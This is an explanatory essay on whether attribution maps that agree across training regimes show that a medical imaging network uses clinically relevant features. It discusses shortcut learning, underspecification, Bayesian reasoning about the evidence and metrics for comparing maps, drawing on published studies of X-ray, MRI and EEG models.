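# Does agreement between attribution maps across training regimes show that a medical model is clinically relevant?

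## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Neural networks can now read many kinds of medical image. For example, they can estimate the probability that a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs or that a brain scan shows signs of early Alzheimer's disease, but they don't give reasons for their estimates. Researchers usually try to explain these outputs with an attribution map, which scores each part of the image by how much it influenced the output. The scores are displayed as a coloured overlay, so the map is also called a saliency map or heatmap. Researchers often train a network in several ways, compute maps for each version, find the same regions highlighted every time, and conclude that the network has learned clinically meaningful features.

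Pulling a lower wisdom tooth can injure the inferior alveolar nerve if the tooth sits close to the mandibular canal, the channel in the jaw that carries the nerve. In *Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar and Mandibular Canal*, Rubak, Haghighat and colleagues (2026) trained networks to judge from panoramic X-rays whether tooth and canal overlap. Eight dentists had each labelled a share of the 5,416 cropped images, and the researchers treated each share as a separate clinic's data. They trained the same network on one clinic's images alone (local training), on all the images pooled (central training), and by federated training, in which clinics keep their images and exchange only the model's learned parameters.

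On a common test set, the central model reached an AUC of 0.831, the federated model 0.757, and the eight local models 0.672 on average. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The average maps of the central and federated models concentrated around the tooth and canal, while those of several local models were more diffuse or inconsistent. Rubak and colleagues considered these patterns consistent with the idea that models which generalise better "learn features anchored to the clinically relevant anatomy".

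Stated more bluntly than the researchers state it, the argument is that the maps agree across training regimes, so the highlighted features are not accidents of one training run and are therefore clinically relevant. The researchers caution that such maps are "informational but not definitive explanations" and need sanity checks and, where experts have outlined the true region, a quantitative test of location. The agreement is also less impressive because every crop had the molar at its centre, so a map that merely favoured the middle of the frame would have highlighted the right anatomy too.

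### How a classifier learns, and where its maps come from

An image classifier is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, it receives labelled images in small batches (32 at a time in the wisdom-tooth study) and computes a score for each class. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the labels. The training algorithm calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats the process with the next batch. Nothing in this procedure refers to anatomy, so the classifier can learn any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss.

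Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. Each layer slides small filters over the output of the layer before it and produces a stack of feature maps, grids that show where each filter's pattern occurs. Early layers respond to edges and textures, later ones to larger structures. Because medical datasets are small, training often starts from weights learned on ImageNet, a collection of over a million everyday photographs.

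A gradient map shows how much the score $S$ of a chosen class would change if each pixel $x_i$ of an image changed slightly. The network first computes $S$ for the image, and the computer then works backwards from $S$ to find the derivative $\partial S/\partial x_i$ for each pixel. Training uses the same backward calculation, but here the weights stay fixed. Pixels with large derivatives appear bright. *Adding the third dimension*, a study of temporal lobe epilepsy, uses this basic version on brain scans. Its weakness is that a derivative describes only tiny changes. If a tumour has already pushed the score close to its ceiling, making the tumour slightly fainter barely changes the score, and the gradient there can be near zero. A variant called Integrated Gradients is meant to avoid this by averaging the derivatives along a path from a blank image to the real one.

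Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. It averages the gradient of the class score over all $N$ positions $p$ of feature map $A^c$, which gives that feature map a single weight. It then adds the weighted feature maps together, sets negative values to zero, and stretches the result to the size of the image:

$$w_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^c_p},\qquad M_p=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_c w_c A^c_p\Big)$$

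The stretching matters because the original map is coarse. In ResNet-34, the network in the wisdom-tooth study, the last convolutional layer has 7 × 7 positions for a 224 × 224 pixel image. Each position corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel square, so a map from that layer cannot show which edge or texture inside the square affected the output.

Perturbation maps are made without gradients, by covering one small patch of the image at a time, rerunning the network, and recording how much worse the output gets. *DeepBand*, a system for reading the coloured lines on rapid test strips, fills each patch with the average pixel value. The result depends on the size of the patch and on what fills it, since a flat grey square may never have appeared in the training images.

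Two other methods are common. SHAP estimates how much each input contributes to the output, averaged over many combinations of the other inputs being present or absent. The method comes from a game theory rule for dividing a payout among cooperating players. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network, distributing it at each layer according to fixed rules until it reaches the input.

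### What changes from one training regime to the next

A training regime is everything about how a model was trained, including its data and their preprocessing, its starting weights, which layers were free to change, and where the training took place. The smallest possible change is a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the data. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that maps can differ from a change of seed alone. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) reports that the same network learned different features under different seeds, data orders and dropout rates (dropout switches off random units during training). Agreement between maps is therefore not guaranteed, and it is a real finding when it occurs.

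Cross-validation changes which patients a model learns from. Moroze, Zikopoulos and Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Explainable 3D CNNs link regional and network level disruption in early Parkinson's*, divided 200 brain scans into four parts and trained four networks, each on a different set of three parts. They concluded from the correlations between the networks' attribution maps that all four held "similar representations" of the disease. Any two networks shared 100 of their 150 training scans.

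Other comparisons vary how much of a pretrained network may change. Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, adapted a large network pretrained on many recordings of brain waves (EEG) to new tasks in two ways, either training all its weights or training only the final classifier and keeping the rest frozen. They also trained the same architecture from scratch, and ran each version five times.

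In federated training, a server sends the current weights to every site, each site trains on its own data, and the server averages the returned weights in proportion to each site's number of images. The cycle then repeats. The sites never see each other's patient data, but they start every round from the same weights.

The regimes can also differ in their training images. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a vision-language model, one on liver CT scans with contrast agent and the other on scans without it. The copies' attention maps, which show how the model internally weights parts of an image, had an average cosine similarity of 0.651, where 1 means identical patterns.

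Researchers run such checks less often than their confident claims suggest. A review of 75 brain-imaging studies, *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024), found that 62 had not tested the robustness of their explanations. Three compared models trained on different sources of data, and all three reported stable explanations. Yet the review also cites evidence that networks differing only in their random starting weights gave markedly different explanations. It is odd that the larger change, to the training data, affected the explanations less, but the studies used different tasks and measures of similarity, so the two findings are hard to compare directly.

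### Four meanings of "clinically relevant"

In some papers, "clinically relevant" means only that the attribution map highlights the diseased part of the body. *Interpretable Image-Level Acne Severity Grading via EfficientNet-B0 Transfer Learning and Grad-CAM* (2026) describes heatmaps that concentrate on the cheeks, the forehead and the skin around the mouth, where acne clusters, and rightly calls this "plausibility evidence, not clinical proof".

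A stronger meaning is that the model uses a sign doctors recognise. For an enlarged heart, that sign is the widened outline of the heart on a chest X-ray. A patient with heart disease may also have a pacemaker, and a network could learn to spot the device instead. In the correctly detected cases shown in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026), the Grad-CAM maps stay on the outline even when a device is in the picture. In a case the model missed, the map had moved off the outline. The paper treats all these maps as hypothesis-generating, because the impression they give depends on which examples are chosen.

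The phrase can also mean that the feature stays tied to the disease in other patients and other hospitals. A map can look plausible even when this is not true. Monfared, Gharib and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images*, trained a network on a set of 162 images and found its activation concentrated in the central prostate and pelvic region. They took this as support for the hypothesis that it had learned "clinically relevant imaging features rather than spurious correlations". Its AUC was 0.905 on 33 held-out images from the same collection but 0.494, about chance, on slices from an outside dataset. Whatever the network had learned did not carry over to the outside images, but these also came in a different file format and went through different processing, so the drop does not prove that it had learned nothing about cancer.

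Finally, "clinically relevant" may mean that using the model helps patients. For wisdom teeth, that would mean fewer injured nerves or fewer unnecessary CT scans. Rubak and colleagues say their work aims at such benefits, but they did not set out to measure them.

From here on, a clinically relevant feature is a sign or consequence of the disease that stays associated with it in other patients and hospitals. Location alone is too weak a standard, because the heart region contains both the heart's outline and the pacemaker. Requiring recognised signs is too strict, because it would exclude genuine signs that nobody has described yet, and finding those is part of the appeal of this work. Benefit to patients is the ultimate goal, but it also depends on staff, decision thresholds and available treatments, so a model with sound features can fail to deliver it. Data can also refute a claim that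 a feature is relevant in the sense chosen here. The definition includes other patients as well as other hospitals because pacemakers accompany heart disease in every hospital but don't help find the disease in someone whom no doctor has treated.

### Faithfulness, plausibility, reliance and shortcuts

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model computes. One attribution method, LeGrad, failed a test of faithfulness in *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*. Replacing the weights in the last block of the networks with random ones changed the predicted class in between a third and two thirds of the images. LeGrad's maps hardly changed, correlating above 0.93 with the originals, so they were a poor guide to the networks' decisions.

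Plausibility is how well a map agrees with what experts regard as the evidence. A heatmap that highlights an acne patient's inflamed spots is plausible whether or not the network used them. Researchers usually score plausibility by measuring the overlap between the map and an expert's outline. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) points out that neither the map nor the outline is the model.

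A model relies on a feature if changing only that feature changes its output. The same echocardiography paper tests this on networks that use heart ultrasound to estimate what share of its blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. It replaces the ventricle in the images with a matched substitute, and does the same to a control area of equal size. If the estimate changes more when the ventricle is replaced than when the control area is, the network relies on the ventricle. A high overlap score cannot replace such a test. For example, *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) uses a brain-tumour dataset in which a documented bias lets a network classify tumours from information outside the tumour.

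A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data for reasons other than the disease, or whatever else the label is supposed to record. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues found a likely shortcut when they trained EEG networks to tell whether people were moving, or imagining moving, their left or right fist. The cue for each movement was a marker on the left or right of a screen, and people's eyes tend to follow such markers. Most of the networks did little better than chance on new people, and their maps centred on the electrodes near the eyes. This pattern recurred across runs, so a map can repeat across training regimes and still highlight a shortcut. Two of the five fully fine-tuned networks exceeded 70% accuracy. Their maps showed a different pattern, towards the temples, which the researchers suspect reflects brain activity related more to eye movement than to hand movement.

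### How far published studies take the inference

Some papers draw only a weak conclusion from agreement between maps. *Automatic rating of incomplete hippocampal inversions evaluated across multiple cohorts* studies a variation in the shape of the hippocampus, and its maps centre on the hippocampus and its surroundings under every training method. The paper calls this a sanity check. A network that ignored the hippocampus when rating it would be faulty, and the maps give some assurance that this network does not ignore it.

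*Towards Case-based Interpretability for Medical Federated Learning* (Latorre, Petrychenko and colleagues, 2024) makes a similarly restrained claim. The study trained one network centrally and one federally to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, using three public chest X-ray collections to stand in for three hospitals. The federated version also had noise added to its training updates for privacy. The paper claims only that the SHAP maps "highlighted the same regions" when both models correctly detected an effusion. That restraint was wise, because the models performed differently. On the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive results that are correct, the federated model scored 0.716 and the central one 0.857. On a fourth collection that neither had trained on, they scored 0.781 and 0.864. The two models therefore gave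 different answers on a good many images, but the maps shown come only from cases that both got right.

Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*, trained networks to sort 12,314 people without diagnosed mental illness into ten groups by age and sex. They repeated the training 20 times on different random splits and computed two attribution maps: a gradient map, and an occlusion map made by blanking out one brain region at a time and recording the fall in the class probability. The relevance of most regions stayed within a narrow range from run to run, and they wrote that deep learning "consistently localizes task-discriminative brain biomarkers". But each run used 10,000 of the same 12,314 people for training, so any two training sets overlapped by about four fifths. The reported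 correlation of 0.92 compares the two attribution methods after averaging over the runs, so it does not measure how well one run matches another. The task also involved no disease, so these are biomarkers of age and sex.

In *Generalizable, Reproducible, and Neuroscientifically Interpretable Imaging Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2020) built an attention map into their network and compared the average maps from two databases with no patients in common, an in-house one of 716 people and a public one of 1,116. The maps correlated at 0.59 across 273 brain regions. They call this "strong reproducibility", which is generous, since at 0.59 one map accounts for about 35% of the variation in the other. Other results strengthen the case for their conclusion that brain scans could yield a biomarker to support early diagnosis. Networks trained on either database classified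 patients in the other with 86% to 87% accuracy, and the predicted probability of disease tracked cognitive test scores and proteins in the spinal fluid.

*A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026), whose models use clinical data as well as scans, offers a narrower reading. The Mini-Mental State Examination, a short cognitive test, was the most important clinical feature in both of its cohorts, which is unsurprising because doctors use the same test to make the diagnosis. The ranking of the other features for each diagnosis changed between cohorts. The paper concludes that a general cognitive signal was stable, and that agreement on the top feature does not mean the whole decision rule has carried over.

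## What agreement between training runs can and cannot show

Suppose a research group trains a network under two regimes and the attribution maps agree. How much this should raise the group's confidence that the network uses signs of the disease depends on how often the maps would also agree if the network used a shortcut. If a shortcut would produce the same agreement nearly every time, the group should be barely more confident than before, even if the maps look very similar.

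### How much agreement is worth

Bayes' rule turns the question into arithmetic. Let $R$ stand for the hypothesis that the network relies on a clinically relevant feature, $S$ for the hypothesis that it relies on a shortcut, and $A$ for the observation that the maps agree. Then

$$\frac{P(R\mid A)}{P(S\mid A)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(A\mid R)}{P(A\mid S)}$$

The left side is the odds of $R$ against $S$ after the group sees the maps agree. It equals the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely agreement is under $R$ than under $S$. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

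The numbers here are illustrative. The group starts with even odds. It expects the maps to agree with probability 0.9 if the network uses disease signs and 0.8 if it uses a shortcut. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so agreement raises the probability of relevance from 0.50 to only 0.53. If one of the two regimes removes the suspected shortcut, a network that had depended on it must use something else. Agreement under the shortcut hypothesis $S$ then becomes unlikely, with a probability of, say, 0.1. The ratio rises to 0.9/0.1, or 9, and agreement raises the probability of relevance from 0.50 to 0.90.

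In the first design, disagreement has a probability of 0.1 under $R$ and 0.2 under $S$, so observing it lowers the probability of relevance from 0.50 to 0.33. In the design that removes the shortcut, disagreement lowers that probability to 0.10. Agreement in the first design is likely under both hypotheses, so it raises the probability of relevance by much less than disagreement lowers it.

If the group ran 19 weak comparisons and found agreement in each, at a ratio of 1.125, the combined evidence would still be weaker than a single agreement at a ratio of 9. Nineteen would be enough if the comparisons were independent, because their ratios would then multiply, but they aren't independent.

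The example simplifies in two ways. A real network can use a disease sign and a shortcut together, so $R$ and $S$ are the ends of a scale. It also matters where the maps agree. If every map highlighted a text label in the corner of the X-ray, agreement would expose the shortcut. The figure of 0.8 applies to the harder case, in which the shortcut lies near the diseased area or is spread across the whole image, and the maps look reasonable whether the network uses the disease sign or the shortcut.

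### Why shortcuts survive retraining

Training regimes have a great deal in common, so agreement between them adds little independent evidence. They usually share images. In the Parkinson's study by Moroze and colleagues, any two networks had two thirds of their training scans in common. They also share labels. In *Agree to Disagree*, software produced the labels by extracting diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, so every retrained network learned from any mistakes the software had made. Regimes also share preprocessing, such as the cropping that put every wisdom tooth at the centre of the frame, and often pretrained weights.

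In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) pretrained the language model BERT five times with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. All 100 models had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed in how far they relied on stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. Models from the same pretraining run tended to rely on this shortcut to a similar degree, so pretraining had partly determined its strength. Many medical networks start from the same ImageNet weights, and comparing them with one another cannot show what those weights contributed to all of them.

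Even runs that shared only a dataset would often learn the same feature, because networks tend to learn the easiest predictive feature first, a tendency called simplicity bias. Training adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss fastest, and learning a feature that a few filters can detect, such as overall brightness or a metal object, lowers it early. Once the network classifies most of its training images correctly, the loss is close to zero and the gradients are small, so further training does little to teach it subtler signs. A new seed changes the initial weights but not which feature is easiest to learn.

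In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) selected 433 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection, without changing any pixels or labels. In the training and validation sets, every X-ray of an enlarged heart had been taken from front to back and every normal one from back to front. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on 275 images. Its accuracy was 97.9% on the 48 validation images, 98.2% on test images that kept the link between disease and direction, and 39.6% on 53 test images that reversed the link.

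A network that used only the direction of the X-ray would have got nearly all of the reversed images wrong, so this one had probably also learned something about the heart. Even so, it did no better than chance when the two cues conflicted. Zhang and colleagues present the case as a motivating example and point out that they created the perfect association themselves by choosing the images.

"Stable" in their title means that the training loss falls and settles, even while the model's answers remain systematically wrong by an independent standard. The researchers computed no attribution maps, but anyone comparing maps would face a problem with this data. A group could retrain on those 275 images with new seeds, or divide them among simulated hospitals, and every regime would contain the same perfect association. The maps might even look convincing, because an X-ray taken from front to back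 magnifies the heart's shadow, which puts part of the evidence for the direction at the heart itself.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* compares attribution maps from networks trained on chest X-rays. The researchers trained biased networks to detect pleural effusion on 10,000 X-rays, chosen so that nearly all the patients with an effusion were women and nearly all those without one were men. They trained other networks to detect effusions from balanced data, and others to recognise sex. For each network, they ranked the regions of the image by attribution. After they controlled for the balanced network's ranking, the biased network's ranking still correlated with the sex classifier's at about 0.9 for one architecture and nearly 0.8 for another.

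The researchers then repeated the comparison with several seeds, and the correlations barely changed. They ran this check only on photographs of faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut, but it is still good evidence that attribution can follow a shortcut from run to run. In the chest X-rays, the cues to sex seemed to be spread widely, perhaps because breast tissue casts a faint shadow over much of the image. A shortcut like that would be hard to recognise from a single map.

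### Equally accurate networks can use different features

But shortcuts don't always produce agreement. Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on everyday photographs, with a small, faint patch added to the corner of every car image. After 20 passes through the marked data, accuracy on unmarked cars had dropped by an average of 28 percentage points across five seeds. The standard deviation was 19 points, so runs exposed to the same shortcut differed widely in how much accuracy they lost.

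D'Amour and colleagues explain such differences by distinguishing two kinds of failure. In a structural failure, the shortcut predicts the label so well that a model cannot reach the best possible accuracy without it, so identically trained models should share the defect. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. In underspecification, the training data allow many solutions that do equally well on held-out images, and something arbitrary, such as the random seed, determines which one training finds.

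One test for underspecification used ten networks fine-tuned to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The networks differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning. Their AUCs varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. There were fewer images from that camera type, but this could not easily explain the whole difference. A similar test on photographs of skin conditions gave weaker evidence of underspecification. Accuracy varied between networks within some skin types, but the variation looked larger than sampling noise for only one type.

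According to *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), underspecification in practice often appears as variation between random seeds. To measure this variation, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 networks for each of 20 combinations of medical dataset and architecture, varying only the starting weights of the last layer. They could not statistically distinguish the accuracy of 998 of the 1,000 networks from that of the best network with the same dataset and architecture. This is partly because small test sets make differences hard to detect, and in one breast-ultrasound group the accuracies spanned as much as 16 percentage points.

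The diagnoses varied too. With one architecture, the 50 networks gave conflicting diagnoses for half of the breast-ultrasound images. Other images received the same wrong diagnosis from all 50, so agreement did not guarantee a correct answer. Lockfisch and colleagues compared only the diagnoses, not the maps.

Networks can also give the same diagnosis for different reasons. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term decision-basis multiplicity for cases where models of comparable accuracy put an image in the same class but associate that class with different parts of the input. In *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, Poudel and Veksler (2026) trained a small convolutional network, a pretrained ResNet50 and a vision transformer to recognise cancer in lung CT scans. The predicted probabilities correlated at about 0.99 between networks,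 but the attribution maps correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25.

The maps came from LIME, which hides random sets of image segments and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs. Because the sets are random, two LIME maps of the same network can also differ. Poudel and Veksler did not measure that difference, so some of the disagreement between the networks' maps may come from LIME, and their conclusion that the networks used "fundamentally different visual reasoning" is too strong.

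*Agree to Disagree* found disagreement after much smaller changes. The researchers retrained a single architecture to detect pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) on chest X-rays. They scored the consistency of the SHAP maps by training a simple classifier to tell which network a map came from. The score is 1 if the classifier is only guessing and 0 if it is always right. The average was 0.33, which means the classifier was right about 83% of the time. This test is demanding because even a slight difference between the maps, if it is systematic, is enough for the classifier to identify the network.

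In the same paper's results for handwritten digits, most of the neural networks scored below 0.1 for consistency. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier whose training leaves much less to chance, scored 0.94, even though it was the least accurate model on that task. High consistency can therefore come from the training procedure itself, regardless of the quality of the features.

Simplicity bias tends to make training runs agree, while underspecification lets them differ, and which effect is stronger depends on the data. When one feature is both easy to detect and highly predictive, most runs should learn to use it, whether it is a tumour or a scanner artefact. When several features are about equally useful, runs are more likely to differ. Agreement between maps therefore means that one feature, or one set of features, probably dominates in the data, but it does not show whether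 those features are clinically relevant or artefacts.

### Consistent maps of the wrong property

*Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) shows that consistency can be a poor guide to relevance. The study used 1,367 AI-generated pictures that 25 people had rated for how authentic they looked and, separately, for their quality. The researchers froze six pretrained networks and trained a small add-on for each one to predict the authenticity rating. They trained each add-on ten times, with new random starting weights and a new split of the pictures each time.

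The two ratings correlated at 0.84, so a model could predict authenticity fairly well by tracking quality. To check for this, the researchers calculated a partial correlation, which measures how well the predictions match the authenticity ratings after removing the part of each that quality can explain. The table lists this figure alongside the consistency of the Grad-CAM maps across the ten runs. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area two highlighted regions share divided by the total area they cover. Here, the regions are the top 5% of pixels in each map.

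| Network | Correlation between maps | IoU | Partial correlation with authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The two VGG networks learned almost nothing about authenticity beyond what quality explains, and their predictions matched the quality ratings better than the authenticity ratings they were trained on. Yet their maps were as consistent as any, and VGG16 had the highest IoU of all. Choosing a network by the consistency of its maps would therefore have meant choosing VGG16, which had the weakest link to authenticity apart from quality. EfficientNetB3 had much less consistent maps but the second-highest partial correlation. Quality may be more than a shortcut here, since people may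 well judge authenticity partly by it. Still, it would be a mistake to read the VGG maps as showing what makes a picture look authentic, as distinct from well made.

The correlations are near-perfect partly because the network is frozen. Its feature maps for a given picture are identical in every run, so only the weights that Grad-CAM gives them can change. Re Depaolini and Hasson acknowledge that their figures measure the stability of the add-on, not of the whole network. The same caution applies to medical studies that freeze the pretrained layers and retrain only the last one or two.

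The researchers also averaged the ten maps that each architecture produced for a picture and compared these averages between architectures. Agreement was generally weak. With Grad-CAM, maps from the four non-VGG networks tended to agree moderately with one another, while the VGG maps looked different. With a method that masks patches of pixels, the correlations between architectures averaged close to zero, except between the two VGG networks, where the correlation reached 0.35. Agreement was also highest between those two with LIME.

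Under two of the three methods, the two networks that agreed best had both learned to track quality. This isn't surprising, because they have much the same design, one with 16 layers and the other with 19. Changing the architecture tests more than changing the seed does, but it won't expose a proxy that both architectures tend to learn.

### What agreement does rule out

Agreement still has some value. A network with millions of weights and a few hundred training images can learn patterns that exist only in its training sample, or that it found only because of its starting weights. Such patterns should usually disappear when the seed or the split changes, so they are unlikely to explain maps that stay the same.

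The earlier example can include this possibility, again with made-up numbers. Suppose the group gives a probability of 0.40 to a relevant feature, 0.40 to a shortcut present in all the data, and 0.20 to a feature peculiar to one run. Suppose also that the maps would agree with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05 under these three explanations, respectively. Once the maps agree, the probabilities of the explanations become 0.52, 0.46 and 0.01. Agreement usefully almost eliminates the run-specific feature, but it also raises the probability of the shortcut from 0.40 to 0.46.

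Agreement between training runs is most useful where run-specific features are a serious worry, as with small datasets and networks trained from scratch. The Alzheimer's study by Jin and colleagues used two databases with no patients in common, so agreement between them is evidence against quirks of either database. Comparing two seeds of the same model can only provide evidence against effects of the seed. Neither comparison excludes a shortcut that is present in both sets of scans.

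Agreement between maps also has a practical benefit. *Agree to Disagree* points out that users don't expect a model's explanations to change after a minor update. A hospital that retrains its software every few months has reason to want stable maps, even though stability doesn't show whether the software uses the right evidence.

### Can networks use genuine signs and still disagree?

Re Depaolini and Hasson call consistent explanations a necessary but not sufficient condition for psychological relevance. Consistency is not sufficient for clinical relevance either, but it is doubtful that it is necessary, because many diseases leave more than one sign. When a failing heart causes fluid to build up in the lungs, an X-ray may show both hazy lungs and an enlarged heart. Two training runs could produce networks that rely mainly on different signs, one on the haze and the other on the heart. Their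 attribution maps would differ even though both highlighted genuine evidence.

Something like this may have happened in *Agree to Disagree*, where the networks were detecting that condition. Their maps differed both in the lungs and heart and in the background. The researchers regard both kinds of difference as undesirable, because an ideal model would learn every causal link in the data. That ideal is reasonable, but a network that has learned only one of two genuine signs is incomplete, which is a different fault from relying on a shortcut.

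When a disease has several genuine signs, agreement between runs can lower the probability that a model is clinically relevant instead of raising it. Suppose a network using disease signs has a probability of only 0.5 of producing the same maps in both runs, while a network using a shortcut still has a probability of 0.8. Starting from even odds, agreement now lowers the probability of relevance to 0.38, and disagreement raises it to 0.71. Very close agreement could therefore suggest a shortcut when a disease has many scattered signs, particularly if the images also contain one conspicuous marker that every run would easily find. A group should decide how many usable signs the disease has before comparing any maps.

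Maps can also differ more than the networks do. In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, the overlap between map and anatomy varied eight times as much across training seeds as the score from replacing parts of the ultrasound image. At least in those models, comparing the maps would have exaggerated the differences in what the networks relied on. A group whose maps disagree would do well to test what each network relies on before concluding that the runs learned different things.

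## How to measure whether attribution maps agree

Researchers often judge agreement by eye from a few heatmaps. Metrics are better, but relying on only one can be misleading. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compared the maps a chest X-ray network produced before and after fine-tuning. The average IoU of 0.777 suggests close agreement, but the average correlation of 0.220 suggests very little.

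To measure agreement meaningfully, researchers need to decide, in this order, which images to use, whether to drop the misclassified ones, how to put the maps on a common scale, which measures to compute, what baseline to compare the results with, and how many seeds and attribution methods to cover.

### Choosing the images and scaling the maps

Both networks should get the same images, cropped and preprocessed in the same way, and neither should have trained on them. Cross-validation makes the last condition hard to meet, because every image is in the training set of all the networks but one. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) accounts for this by comparing, for each image, the map from the one network that did not train on it with the maps from the networks that did.

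The maps must also explain the same output, such as the score for pleural effusion. If each map explains the class its own network scored highest, two maps can differ simply because the networks predicted different diagnoses.

The next decision is whether to keep only the images that both networks classified correctly. Elangovan and Ting do this so that a change in the maps can't merely reflect a corrected mistake. That is a fair reason, but the filter also removes the images on which the networks are most likely to differ. *Sparks of Explainability* sorts the comparisons into two sets, one for images that both networks got right and one for images that only one got right. This design is better because it takes almost no extra work and shows how much the filter affects the results. It still leaves out images that both networks got wrong, where a shared shortcut could show up.

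Raw attributions have no common unit, so the maps need scaling. One option is to rescale each map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, but a single very bright pixel then pushes everything else towards 0. Another is to divide each map by its total, which turns it into a probability distribution but discards its overall strength, so a map with only weak attributions looks as strong as any other. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares networks' maps with records of where people looked, stresses that this conversion determines which properties of a map are preserved.

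The group also has to decide how to handle negative values. When a region counts towards the disease in one network and against it in the other, taking absolute values can make the two maps look identical there, whereas setting negative values to zero leaves them different.

Stretching a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM map to 224 × 224 gives 50,176 pixels but still only 49 independent values. Two unrelated maps with 49 independent values would have a correlation above 0.28 or below −0.28 about one time in twenty. Nearly any correlation would be significant in a test that treats all 50,176 pixels as independent. Researchers should therefore compare coarse maps at their original size and base their statistics on the number of patients and training runs.

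### What each measure misses

To compute IoU, the group turns each map into a mask by keeping only the highest values, and then takes the shared area over the total area:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|M_a\cap M_b|}{|M_a\cup M_b|}$$

IoU doesn't depend on how bright the map is inside the mask. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) found in experiments on artificial images that IoU did not reflect changes in how strongly the maps focused on different objects. IoU is also 0 whether two masks just miss each other or are at opposite corners of the image.

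The Dice score is twice the area shared by two masks, divided by the sum of their areas. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (2023) computes it on the top 5% of each map. It also computes a correlation, because the masks lose the gradations in the original maps.

The Pearson correlation uses those gradations. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two maps' values at pixel $i$, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are their averages, then

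$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

The correlation between two maps runs from −1 to 1 and doesn't change if one map is uniformly brighter or has more contrast. But it treats every pixel separately, so two maps that trace the same thin structure a few pixels apart can have a correlation close to zero. Correlation can also overstate agreement. Maps of a chest X-ray are often dark in the corners, outside the body, and that shared darkness raises the correlation even if the maps disagree inside the chest.

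The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. It compares small windows of the two maps by their mean $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, and averages the results:

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) uses SSIM to check whether maps change after quantisation, which stores a network's weights at lower precision. SSIM is good at detecting changes in local pattern. But if both windows are blank, the means, variances and covariance are all zero, so only the constants remain and the score is 1, the maximum. Two mostly empty maps can therefore score highly even if they highlight different regions.

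The earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, treats each map as a pile of earth with a total of 1. It is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other:

$$W=\min_f\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,d_{ij}$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the amount moved from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. Unlike IoU, this measure distinguishes a near miss from a distant one. But a short move adds little to it, even if the move is very important clinically, such as from the outline of the heart to a pacemaker wire beside it.

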